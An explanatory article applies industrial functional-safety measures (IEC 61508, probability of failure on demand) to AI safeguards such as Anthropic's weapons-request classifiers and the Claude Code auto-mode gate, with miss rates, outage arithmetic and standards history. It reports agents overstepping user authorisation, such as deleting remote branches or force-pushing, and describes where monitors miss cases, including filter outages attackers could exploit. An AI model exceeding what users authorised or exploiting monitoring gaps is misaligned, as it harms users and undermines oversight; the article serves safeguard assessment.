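# Estimating how often AI safeguards fail from the record of challenges they have met

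## What counts as an AI safeguard failing on demand?

An AI safeguard is a filter or review step that should stop a dangerous request, output or action before it does harm. Companies that offer large language models use safeguards that might, for example, refuse a request for help with a nerve agent or hold back a command that would erase a company's database. Some dangerous cases still get through, and anyone who relies on a safeguard needs to know roughly how many. The log of what the safeguard has stopped is the natural place to look for an estimate.

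Engineers who protect industrial plant and machinery use a measure called the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a protective function fails when it has to act. The measure is part of IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) equates high safety integrity with a low rate of dangerous failures or a low pfd. The standard sorts required reliability into four bands, called safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below.

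*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), a study of how to set safety integrity levels, describes protective functions that act only in response to a demand, which a hazardous event triggers. An AI safeguard also acts on much harmless traffic, so "demand" needs a careful definition for AI.

### Filters and gates

AI safeguards come in two broad kinds. A filter screens what people ask a model and what the model answers. A review gate approves or refuses each action proposed by an AI agent, which is a model that can run commands, edit files and use other software.

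*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to withhold help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, uses the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it writes) to score every exchange while the answer is still being written. If the score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained language model that needs more computing power. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries.

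The running example of a gate is auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Without it, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a model makes the decision instead. Anthropic launched it on 24 March 2026 (Willison 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

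Many actions never reach that model. File reads and searches skip it because they cannot change anything. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control, also skip it. A user's own rules can let other actions through without a check, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit any code to run. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools, and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

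The classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, returns a single token, block or allow. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same input again and reasons in writing before giving a verdict. The second stage can therefore release a harmless action that the filter flagged, but it cannot catch a dangerous one that the filter allowed.

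Anthropic also gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent is trying to run). It leaves out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into allowing a command. It also leaves out tool outputs, since a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted. A separate probe scans those outputs and adds a warning for the agent. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a human.

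### Four possible outcomes

A demand is a case that reaches the safeguard and would lead to harm if the safeguard let it through. Anthropic gives examples adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent matched a pattern against the branches on the remote server and issued a delete. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name, which might have been somebody else's, and tried to delete it. Neither case involved an attacker. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised.

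The text of a command is often not enough to determine whether it is a demand. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, an ordinary command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one of the paper's two projects, the command is routine because it removes files that the next build will recreate. In the other, it is a demand because it removes the source code and its entire history.

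Every case that reaches a safeguard is either dangerous or harmless, and the safeguard either stops it or passes it.

| | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (a demand) | Correct block. In the log, but looks the same as a false block | Miss, also called a false negative or dangerous failure. No entry marks it |
| Harmless | False block, also called a false positive. In the log, but looks the same as a correct block | Correct pass. No entry marks it |

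A normal log covers the left-hand column. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a hypothetical developer, in which classifiers immediately reject a harmful request or response and log the incident. Claude Code likewise lists blocked actions under a tab named "Recently blocked". Each entry is a recorded challenge, meaning an event in which the safeguard acted, whether or not there was a real demand. The log gives the total for the column but not how that total divides between the two cells. An operator may also keep transcripts of everything that passed, but any misses in them are unlabelled and mixed in with thousands of routine commands. The log can also omit some blocked actions. Anthropic's documentation notes that when the classifier's answer does not parse, Claude Code blocks the action without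 adding it to the list.

The overall refusal rate is easy to confuse with the false-block rate. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, whether harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work for general readers, presents it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false-block rate. The two rates are nearly equal if almost none of the refused queries were dangerous, but someone would have to examine the refusals to find out.

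In that examination, called adjudication, an analyst decides after the event whether a logged case was truly dangerous. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, work through it for a monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre, the analyst can look at what happened next. But an intervention changes what happens next, so a safe stop does not prove that the car needed to brake. The analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention from data recorded before it, and the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction. A blocked deletion in Claude Code raises the same difficulty, and whether the deletion would have been harmful may also depend on what the user wanted.

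### The first published error rates for auto mode

Anthropic published results on three sets of actions along with its description of the design. The first column of figures gives the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked, and the other two give the share of dangerous actions missed.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts |
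|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages, as deployed | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

All three figures come from the developer, Anthropic. The 10,000 calls came from its employees at work, and the 1,000 attempts to send data out were artificial, many of them deliberately obscured. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Seventeen per cent of 52 is only about nine actions, so the true rate is quite uncertain. Even so, Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most informative of the three for ordinary use because it comes from actions the agent really attempted.

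The table also reflects Anthropic's choice to add the reasoning step, which cut false blocks by a factor of about twenty but more than doubled the misses on real overeager actions. The fast filter alone would have missed 6.6% of those actions and blocked about one harmless call in twelve. In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

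The figures describe the gate as it stood in March 2026. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the gate blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study. The current documentation names a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the default classifier. Outside researchers still cite the 17%, as Wu and colleagues did in October 2026. Their own trial of auto mode used another company's model as the classifier, so it did not test the gate that Anthropic ships.

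### A share of demands, and how it turns into harm

A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the number of misses divided by the number of demands. Harmless traffic does not count as a demand. The pfd depends on the demand profile, the mix of dangerous cases that the safeguard meets, so a pfd quoted without that mix is incomplete. For example, auto mode missed 17% of one kind of dangerous case and 5.7% of another, so a user whose demands were split evenly between the two would face a pfd of about 11%.

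To get from a pfd to an amount of harm, one more quantity is necessary, the demand rate, which is the number of demands per unit of time:

expected harmful passes per month = demands per month × pfd

If a hypothetical company's agents sent 100,000 actions a month to the gate, 100 of them dangerous, then at the March error rates the gate would stop 83 of the dangerous actions and miss 17. It would also block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions. The company's log would show about 483 blocks, but it would not show which 83 stopped dangerous actions, and it would have no record of the 17 misses.

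In the same month, harmful passes made up only 0.017% of all actions, which makes the gate look excellent even though it let through about one dangerous action in six. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The gate was wrong 417 times, or on 0.42% of actions. A gate that approved everything would have been wrong only 100 times, or on 0.1% of actions, but its pfd would be 100%.

The two factors can also change separately. If the company switches to a more careful agent and dangerous actions fall from 100 a month to ten, expected harmful passes fall from 17 a month to 1.7, even though the gate is no better than before. If the company's use of agents instead grows tenfold and the share of dangerous actions stays the same, expected harmful passes rise to 170 a month with no change in the gate's pfd.

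Authors define "demand" differently. Salako and Muhammad count every decision by the classifier as a demand, including those on harmless cases. Their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms, two misses and 49,996 correct decisions, which makes four failures in 50,000 demands. The log does not determine a pfd in the narrower sense, because it does not separate correct interventions from correct passes. The classifier missed two demands in ten if eight of the correct decisions were interventions, but two in 2,000 if 1,998 were.

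### Confidence bounds and priors

A pfd calculated from a record is an estimate, and the estimate is less precise when the record is short. Suppose a tester gives a safeguard ten dangerous cases and it misses two, an observed share of 20%. The upper bound on the true pfd at 95% confidence is about 51%, which means that if the true pfd were any higher, ten demands would produce two or fewer misses less than one time in twenty. With 200 misses in 1,000 demands, the observed share is still 20%, but the upper bound drops to about 22%. Both calculations assume that the demands are independent and come from the same mix of cases.

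The 95% in the first result describes the method, which gives a bound at or above the true pfd in at least 95 of every 100 such exercises. It is not the probability that this particular safeguard's pfd lies below 51%. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, which is what they believed about the pfd before they looked at the record, expressed as probabilities. They then use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the record.

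Suppose, for simplicity, that the pfd can only be 10% or 40%. An assessor who initially thinks the two equally likely should be about 62% confident in the lower figure after learning of the two misses in ten. A colleague who was initially 90% confident in the lower figure should end at about 94%. They still disagree after seeing the same ten cases, mostly because they started with different priors. In Salako and Muhammad's method, part of the prior is a single number, the assessor's confidence before seeing the log that the classifier meets its engineering target. When the log is short, much of the final answer depends on that number, so it needs its own evidence, such as the performance of earlier, similar systems.

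## How do IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 calculate the probability of failure on demand?

The pfd estimates so far came from counting misses among known demands. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may go years without a demand, so there is often nothing to count. Engineers instead calculate its pfd from how often such valves break and how long a broken one goes unnoticed.

IEC 61508 applies in any industry. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* lists emergency shutdown systems, industrial robots and automatic train stops among the equipment the standard covers. IEC 61511 is the version for the process industries, such as chemicals, oil and gas. A protective function in those industries needs sensors, a logic solver (usually one or more computers) and devices that carry out the action. For example, if the pressure in a vessel rises too high, a sensor has to detect it, the computer has to trigger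 a shutdown, and a valve has to close. The pfd applies to the function as a whole, because the vessel is unprotected if any of these steps fails.

Engineers first analyse the hazard and work out how much they need to reduce the risk. This determines the safety integrity level (SIL) that the safety function must reach. For functions that rarely act, each SIL corresponds to a range of PFDavg, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand.

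| SIL | PFDavg | As a share of demands |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |

A separate table, in failures per hour, covers functions that act often or continuously. A function that fails on more than one demand in ten gets no level. The standard also does not allow anyone to claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands, as Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld explains in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*.

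### Half the test interval

IEC 61508 defines the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) as mean unavailability, the expected share of time during which the safety function could not act if a demand came.

Suppose a valve can seize up at any moment, at a constant average rate λ, and that nobody can see this from outside. Every τ years a crew carries out a proof test, which reveals a seized valve, and the crew repairs it on the spot. Just after a test, the valve works. The probability that it has seized by some later time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small. PFDavg is the average of that probability between one test and the next:

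PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The factor of one half arises because the valve is about equally likely to seize at any point between two tests, so on average it stays seized for half the interval before anyone finds out.

If the valve seizes once in 25 years on average, λ is 0.04 a year. With a test every year, PFDavg is 0.04 × 1 / 2, or 2%, which falls within SIL 1. Testing the same valve every three months lowers PFDavg to 0.5%, which falls within SIL 2. Both figures are averages over time. With yearly tests, the probability that the valve has seized rises from almost zero just after one test to about 4% just before the next.

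Repair time usually matters little for hidden failures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) tabulates PFDavg for test intervals from six months to ten years, assuming eight hours to restore the equipment. For the valve above, eight hours of repair would add about 0.004 percentage points to the 2%. Failures that a self-test or an alarm reveals at once also add little, because the equipment is down only until somebody notices the alarm and fixes the fault.

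The formula assumes that the proof test finds every failure. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook for a method widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, describes a valve that closes in every test but cannot close in a real emergency, because its actuator is too weak to work against full process pressure. Testing that valve more often would not help, so the handbook adds a separate probability for failures that tests do not find.

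### Unable to act, or able to act and wrong

Software fails because of errors in the program, not because it seizes up or wears out between demands. An error makes the program give the wrong result on certain inputs every time they come up. The program's pfd is the share of demands that involve those inputs.

Statisticians model this as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure each time, like repeated throws of a die. In this model, the program's chance of failing on the next demand doesn't depend on how long ago the last demand came or whether anyone has tested the program since.

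In *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, Ladkin argues that this per-demand probability and PFDavg are different quantities. A program that is always ready to run but gives the wrong answer to one demand in ten has a per-demand pfd of 10%. Its PFDavg is zero, because the share of time during which it is unable to act is zero. Ladkin also gives a formal proof, based on the fact that demands happen at isolated instants. These instants have no length, so failures at them add nothing to an average over time.

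The proof treats PFDavg as purely a share of time, but a note to the definition in IEC 61508 says that two kinds of failure contribute to it. The first is hidden failures that have occurred since the last proof test. The second is "genuine on demand failures", which the demand itself causes and which have a fixed probability per demand. An engineer could arguably count wrong answers from software as the second kind, and PFDavg would then no longer be zero. Either way, λτ/2 leaves out wrong answers, because it depends only on how often the equipment breaks down and how often somebody checks it. Somebody has to examine the answers of running software to find out how often it gets a demand wrong.

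### The number that software inherits

IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the design or operating procedures, and only correcting that cause can eliminate it. All software failures are systematic. According to Hauge and colleagues, the standard requires engineers to quantify only random hardware failures and to treat systematic ones qualitatively. For software, this means that engineers follow recommended development methods but don't have to show how often the finished program fails.

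Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, object that the software must still meet a numerical limit on failures. Suppose a protective function must fail on fewer than 1% of demands, and software decides whether it acts. If the software fails to order a shutdown, the function fails, so the software must also fail on fewer than 1% of demands. The limit for the software is actually stricter, because hardware failures count towards the same 1%. If the sensors and valves cause the function to fail on 0.5% of demands, the software must cause it to fail on less than another 0.5%. They think developers should routinely demonstrate that their software meets its limit, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately.

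Ladkin argues that statistics can apply to systematic failures, despite the objection that such failures are not random. His reason is that a program may be perfectly predictable, but its failures are still unpredictable because they depend on unpredictable inputs. A language model that reviews commands may be even less predictable, since many such models choose their words partly at random and can judge the same command differently at different times.

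A more practical argument for IEC's choice to leave out systematic failures is that nobody can predict their rate with much confidence, because it depends so heavily on the application. Hauge and colleagues accept that this makes the choice understandable, but they still put numbers on systematic failures, since these can make up most of the total. They report that manufacturers often predict failure rates ten or more times lower than those seen in operation, and that one important reason is the omission of systematic failures. A rough estimate seems better than leaving these failures out, which in effect sets their rate to zero.

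The case for estimating a numerical probability of failure is even stronger for an AI safeguard. Reviewers can compare the code of ordinary software with a specification and trace why it reached a decision. But a trained classifier's behaviour comes mostly from its training data, so a well-run development process is weaker evidence that it will catch the next dangerous request. Assessors therefore have to rely more on measured performance.

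However, Ladkin and Littlewood allow a statistical claim about the probability of failure on demand only if the record captures every failure and contains no false reports of failure, and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. A safeguard's log does not meet the first condition, because it has no entry for a challenge the safeguard missed.

### When an AI safeguard is off

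An AI safeguard can fail in both ways. It can be on but make the wrong decision, as auto mode did when it misjudged what a user had consented to, or it can be off. Hauge and colleagues mention alarm loops that a maintenance crew left in override, and a sensor that could not register the pressure because somebody had left its isolation valve closed. Similarly, an engineer might disable an AI filter to trace a fault and forget to turn it back on, or a company might launch a new version of its service without connecting it to the filter. Somebody might also mistype a threshold, so that no score is high enough to trigger a block.

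*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats software as two Bernoulli processes, one for each state. While the software is ready to run, it fails with some probability below one. While it is unavailable, it fails on every demand. Let U be the unavailability, the share of time the safeguard is off, and let m be the probability that it misses a demand while it is running. A demand arrives while the safeguard is off with probability U, and then it always gets through. It arrives while the safeguard is on with probability 1 − U, and then it gets through with probability m. The total is

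pfd = U + (1 − U)m

For this calculation, a dangerous case counts as a demand if it should have reached the safeguard, even if it never did.

The formula for the valve gives U. Suppose a filter silently stops working once a year on average, and its operator checks once a week whether it is on. Then U is 1 × (1/52) / 2, or about 1%. With a daily check it is about 0.14%, and with an hourly check about 0.006%. The next table combines these values with three miss probabilities. One of them, 17%, is auto mode's published figure for real overeager actions in March 2026, and the other two are hypothetical.

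| Check for outages | Total pfd if m = 17% | Total pfd if m = 1% | Total pfd if m = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 17.8% | 1.95% | 1.06% |
| Daily | 17.1% | 1.14% | 0.24% |
| Hourly | 17.0% | 1.01% | 0.11% |

If a classifier misses 17% of demands, checking more often barely lowers the pfd, and no schedule of checks could bring it under 10%, the upper limit of SIL 1. The operator would do better to improve the classifier. If the classifier misses only 0.1% of demands, the pfd with weekly checks is ten times the classifier's own miss rate. The pfd can never fall below U, however good the classifier is.

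The rate of one silent outage a year is an assumption, and an operator would need to replace it with a figure from its own history. That history may omit outages that nobody noticed. The causes of outages are also hard to foresee. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured their assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

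Tests of a classifier provide evidence about m but none about U, because the classifier is switched on during the tests. This applies both to red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the safeguard, and to running a set of dangerous prompts through it. A developer could measure m very precisely in the laboratory without knowing whether the classifier was connected to the live service on a given day.

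### Finding an outage

The simplest check is to send a request that the filter should certainly block and see whether it does. This serves as a proof test for U but is a poor test of m, because a filter that stops a blatant request may still miss a subtle one, just as the valve passed its tests despite its weak actuator.

On a busy service, a gap in the log can reveal an outage. The Anthropic filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would get about 500 flags a day, or 21 an hour. An hour without a flag would almost certainly mean that something had broken, whether or not the usual flags were correct. A company with 1,000 queries a day would average one flag every two days, so a day without flags would be only weak evidence of a fault, and the company would need to run deliberate tests.

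Neither method works well if only part of the traffic escapes the filter. Suppose a routing error sends 2% of requests around it. U is effectively 2% for as long as the error lasts, even though the filter itself never stops. The number of flags falls by about 2%, which nobody would notice, and a test request on the main route is blocked every time. Test requests therefore have to take the same routes as real ones. Hauge and colleagues likewise insist on considering the whole path in industrial systems, from the sensor through the control logic to the valve.

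When checks are frequent, the time needed to repair the filter starts to matter. With hourly checks, a silent outage goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. If the repair then takes two hours and the service keeps running meanwhile, the average outage lasts two and a half hours and U is about 0.03%, five times what it would be if the repair were instant. The operator can avoid this added risk by suspending the service until the filter is repaired.

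A safeguard can also do this automatically. Claude Code, for example, blocks when the classifier's answer does not parse, so that fault causes false blocks and no misses. Plant engineers face the same choice. In an example from Hauge and colleagues, losing hydraulic supply is dangerous if a valve needs hydraulic power to move to its safe position, but safe if the valve moves there by itself when the power fails. U should include only the time when an AI safeguard is off and requests still go through.

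Some failures could belong to either term. Suppose a classifier runs out of time and the system lets the request through. If overloaded servers caused the timeout, the failure can affect any request and belongs in U. If an extremely long request caused it, the failure depends on the input and belongs in m. Ladkin notes that the boundary is flexible and depends on how engineers design the system. An assessor can draw it in either place, as long as each failure is counted exactly once.

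The formula also assumes that demands are no more common during an outage than at other times. If attackers notice that a filter is down and tell each other, far more than 1% of a year's demands could arrive in the 1% of the year when it is off.

### What the standards say about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. A third edition is nearly ready. Voting on Part 1, which sets out the general requirements, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The changes to Part 1 include a clarification of how its scope relates to AI.

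The scheme behind that clarification comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report whose full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It observes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it outright. It then sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far existing methods can assure it:

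- Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer set by hand could qualify.
- Class II covers technology for which the existing standards do only part of the job, but additional methods of design and testing can make up the difference.
- Class III covers technology for which no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

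According to the report, deep learning models, which modern AI safeguards depend on, are more likely to fall in Class II or Class III. A draft of the new scope, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software if developers also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III software, the draft applies SILs only to the hardware that runs it. The final wording may differ, but under this draft the developer of a language-model filter would have to show that the filter belongs in Class II before claiming any SIL for it.

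Work on TS 22440 continues. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

For ordinary software, the new edition allows more use of evidence from past operation. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a project to set requirements for calling existing software "proven in use", meaning that its operating history supports its reliability. That project led to a technical specification in 2016, and IEC (2026) has now incorporated its requirements into Part 3, which covers software. This approach is less established for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls it relatively novel to extend the statistical assumptions behind hardware failures and "proven in use" software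 to the varied conditions in which AI operates.

The standard still largely excludes deliberate attacks. Its third edition requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards and risks, but refers them to separate security standards for anything further. That division may be reasonable for a plant's shutdown valve, but many of the demands on a filter against weapons requests come from people trying to get past it.

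## Is an AI safeguard in low-demand, high-demand or continuous mode?

A filter on a busy AI service works all day, so the PFDavg bands, which apply to functions that rarely act, may look like the wrong table for it. The right table depends on what the standards call the mode of operation. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set out the three modes in IEC 61511:

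- In low-demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year.
- In high-demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come more than once a year.
- In continuous mode, the function keeps the process in a safe state as part of normal operation.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* gives railway signalling as an example of continuous mode, because trains depend on the signals and switches throughout normal running.

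Low-demand functions use the PFDavg bands. For continuous functions, the standards use the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

| SIL | PFH | As years between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 |

The two sets of bands match at one demand a year. A function that fails on one demand in ten, and faces one demand a year, fails on average once in ten years. Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics*, a chipmaker's guide, notes that the upper limit of SIL 1 in the hourly table gives the same rate if a year is rounded to 10,000 hours.

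The definitions of these modes have changed between editions of the standards. In the first edition of IEC 61508, low-demand mode also required that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests, according to Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High*. A valve with a demand every two years and a proof test every five therefore counted as high-demand. The 2010 edition dropped that condition. It also defined high-demand and continuous mode separately, but it treats them alike everywhere else, as Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand observe in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (2011). IEC 61511 originally had only a demand mode and a continuous mode. Its second edition split demand mode into low and high demand, with the boundary at one demand a year, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017).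 IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, still has a definition with the old proof-test condition.

### Why the measure changes

PFDavg suits rare demands, because a seized valve can stay hidden for months before anyone needs it. When demands are frequent, a seized valve soon causes a hazardous event, so engineers ask instead how often it seizes. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, which reproduces IEC text, gives a formula for each case:

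low demand: hazardous events = demands × PFDavg

high demand or continuous: hazardous events = dangerous failures

The second formula does not include the number of demands. The reason is clear from the valve that seizes once in 25 years and has a proof test every year, which has a PFDavg of 2%. At one demand every five years, the low-demand formula gives 0.004 hazardous events a year. At 50 demands a year, it gives one a year, which cannot be right for a valve that seizes only once in 25 years. A demand would arrive about a week after the valve seized, the failure would be obvious, and a crew would repair it. Each seizure would therefore cause one failed demand, which gives about 0.04 hazardous events a year.

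A single formula covers both extremes. If demands arrive at random at an average rate d, and the crew repairs the valve straight after a failed demand, then

hazardous events per year ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dτ)) / (dτ)]

where λ is the failure rate and τ the time between tests. The expression in square brackets is the probability that a demand arrives before the next test finds the fault. With few demands it is close to dτ/2, which gives the low-demand formula. With many demands it approaches 1, so hazardous events level off at λ, however many more demands arrive.

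### The choice that IEC 61511 leaves open

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, of the Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF, report that IEC 61511 permits either measure in high-demand mode and offers no guidance on how to choose. The claim about guidance is slightly too strong, because IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), a correction to the standard, includes a note that the continuous-mode criteria are "normally" appropriate in high-demand mode, although it does not list the exceptions.

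The choice of mode changes the required SIL in their case study of a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. If the pressure gets too high, an automatic valve should open, and a mechanical device should open if the valve does not. Their figures imply that the mechanical device fails on 1% of demands. They tolerate one hazardous event in 10,000 years, so at two demands a year the automatic function needs a PFDavg of 0.5%, which is SIL 2. At 20 demands a year it needs 0.05%, which is SIL 3, and with their illustrative failure rates a crew would have to test the function about 36 times a year. A PFH target stays the same at any demand rate. It would let the automatic function fail once in 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is only SIL 1.

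Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary". He would use average PFD or the rate of hazardous events for both, and keep PFH mainly for continuous mode. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a system with two redundant channels and found that, at intermediate demand rates, the usual PFD formulas were far too pessimistic and the usual PFH formulas could be too optimistic.

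### One filter against three hazards

A safeguard can be in different modes for different hazards. Jin and colleagues give the example of a blowout preventer, the equipment that seals an oil well in an emergency. Drillers also use one part of it, the pipe ram, to hold drill pipe during ordinary work. Counting both uses, the pipe ram is in the high-demand range, but emergencies are rare, so Jin and colleagues measure its safety performance by PFD.

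An AI filter can face an even wider range of demand rates. Suppose a filter misses 1% of demands, whatever the hazard. A real filter would probably have a different pfd for each hazard, but using a single figure isolates the effect of the demand rate.

| Hazard | Demands a year | Mode | Expected harmful passes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | 0.2 | Low-demand | 0.002 (one in 500 years) |
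| Malware for an attack on a hospital | 50 | High-demand | 0.5 (one in two years) |
| Scam messages | 1,000,000 | High-demand | 10,000 (about 27 a day) |

If this service handles ten million requests a day, it will process about 18 billion in five years, and on average one of them will be a real demand for help with a mass-casualty weapon. If the filter flags 0.05% of requests, as Anthropic's did in its trial, it will raise about nine million flags in that time. Despite this volume, the filter is in low-demand mode for the weapons hazard because real demands are so rare.

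A filter that is always on is still in demand mode, because its failure harms nobody until a dangerous case arrives. IEC describes demand mode in much the same way. For scam messages, the difference between demand and continuous mode hardly matters, because a demand arrives every 32 seconds on average and even a short outage lets some through.

The hazard also determines how good a 1% pfd is. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines SILs by pfd, as does the example table in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, uses hazards per hour instead. It argues that AI models, which typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, fall short of the hourly limits. But accuracy is a share of cases, so comparing it with an hourly rate requires knowing how often demands come.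 The hypothetical filter catches 99% of demands. Against the weapons hazard, it lets through about 2 × 10⁻⁷ demands an hour, which is within the SIL 2 band. Against scam messages, it lets through more than one an hour. It would have to miss fewer than one demand in 11 million to get below even the SIL 1 limit for scam messages.

### Frequent use does not reveal every failure

The high-demand formula works for a valve because people notice when the valve fails to act and then repair it. When a filter misses a request for malware, the user gets an answer. Any attack with that malware may come months later, if at all, and the victims may have no way to connect it with the AI service. Nobody corrects the filter, so it goes on missing similar requests.

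Harmful passes therefore keep rising with demands. Doubling the malware demands on the filter doubles expected harmful passes from 0.5 to one a year, whereas raising demands on the valve from 50 to 100 a year leaves hazardous events at about 0.04 a year. For wrong decisions, demands × pfd remains the right formula even in high-demand mode.

Frequent demands don't reveal every fault in industrial equipment either. Eisinger and colleagues stress that a demand serves as a test only if operators record it and check the components afterwards. Jin and colleagues add that a routine demand may not exercise the part that has failed. Holding a drill pipe, for example, cannot show whether the ram would leak. They use θ for the share of the hidden failure rate that routine demands can reveal. For a single component with frequent routine demands, their result is approximately

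pfd ≈ θλ/d + (1 − θ)λτ/2

where d is now the rate of routine demands. For the valve, with 50 routine demands a year and a full test every year, pfd is 0.08% if those demands reveal every failure. If they reveal only 90%, it rises to about 0.27%, and most of that comes from the 10% that stay hidden until the yearly test.

If an AI filter receives scam messages often, operators can quickly notice an outage because the usual flags stop. Noticing outages quickly also helps protect against the rare weapons request. But a blocked scam message gives little evidence that the filter would recognise a weapons request. In the earlier formula, frequent use can keep U, the share of time the filter is off, very low, while m, its chance of missing a demand when it is on, remains unknown for weapons requests.

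The high-demand assumption is more reasonable for destructive actions than for theft, because people are more likely to notice the damage. If a review gate lets an agent delete a database that people use every day, somebody will probably complain within hours, whereas the owner of a password may never find out that the gate let an agent copy it to an outside server. Even when people notice the damage, someone still has to trace it back to the gate's decision.

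### Demands that arrive together

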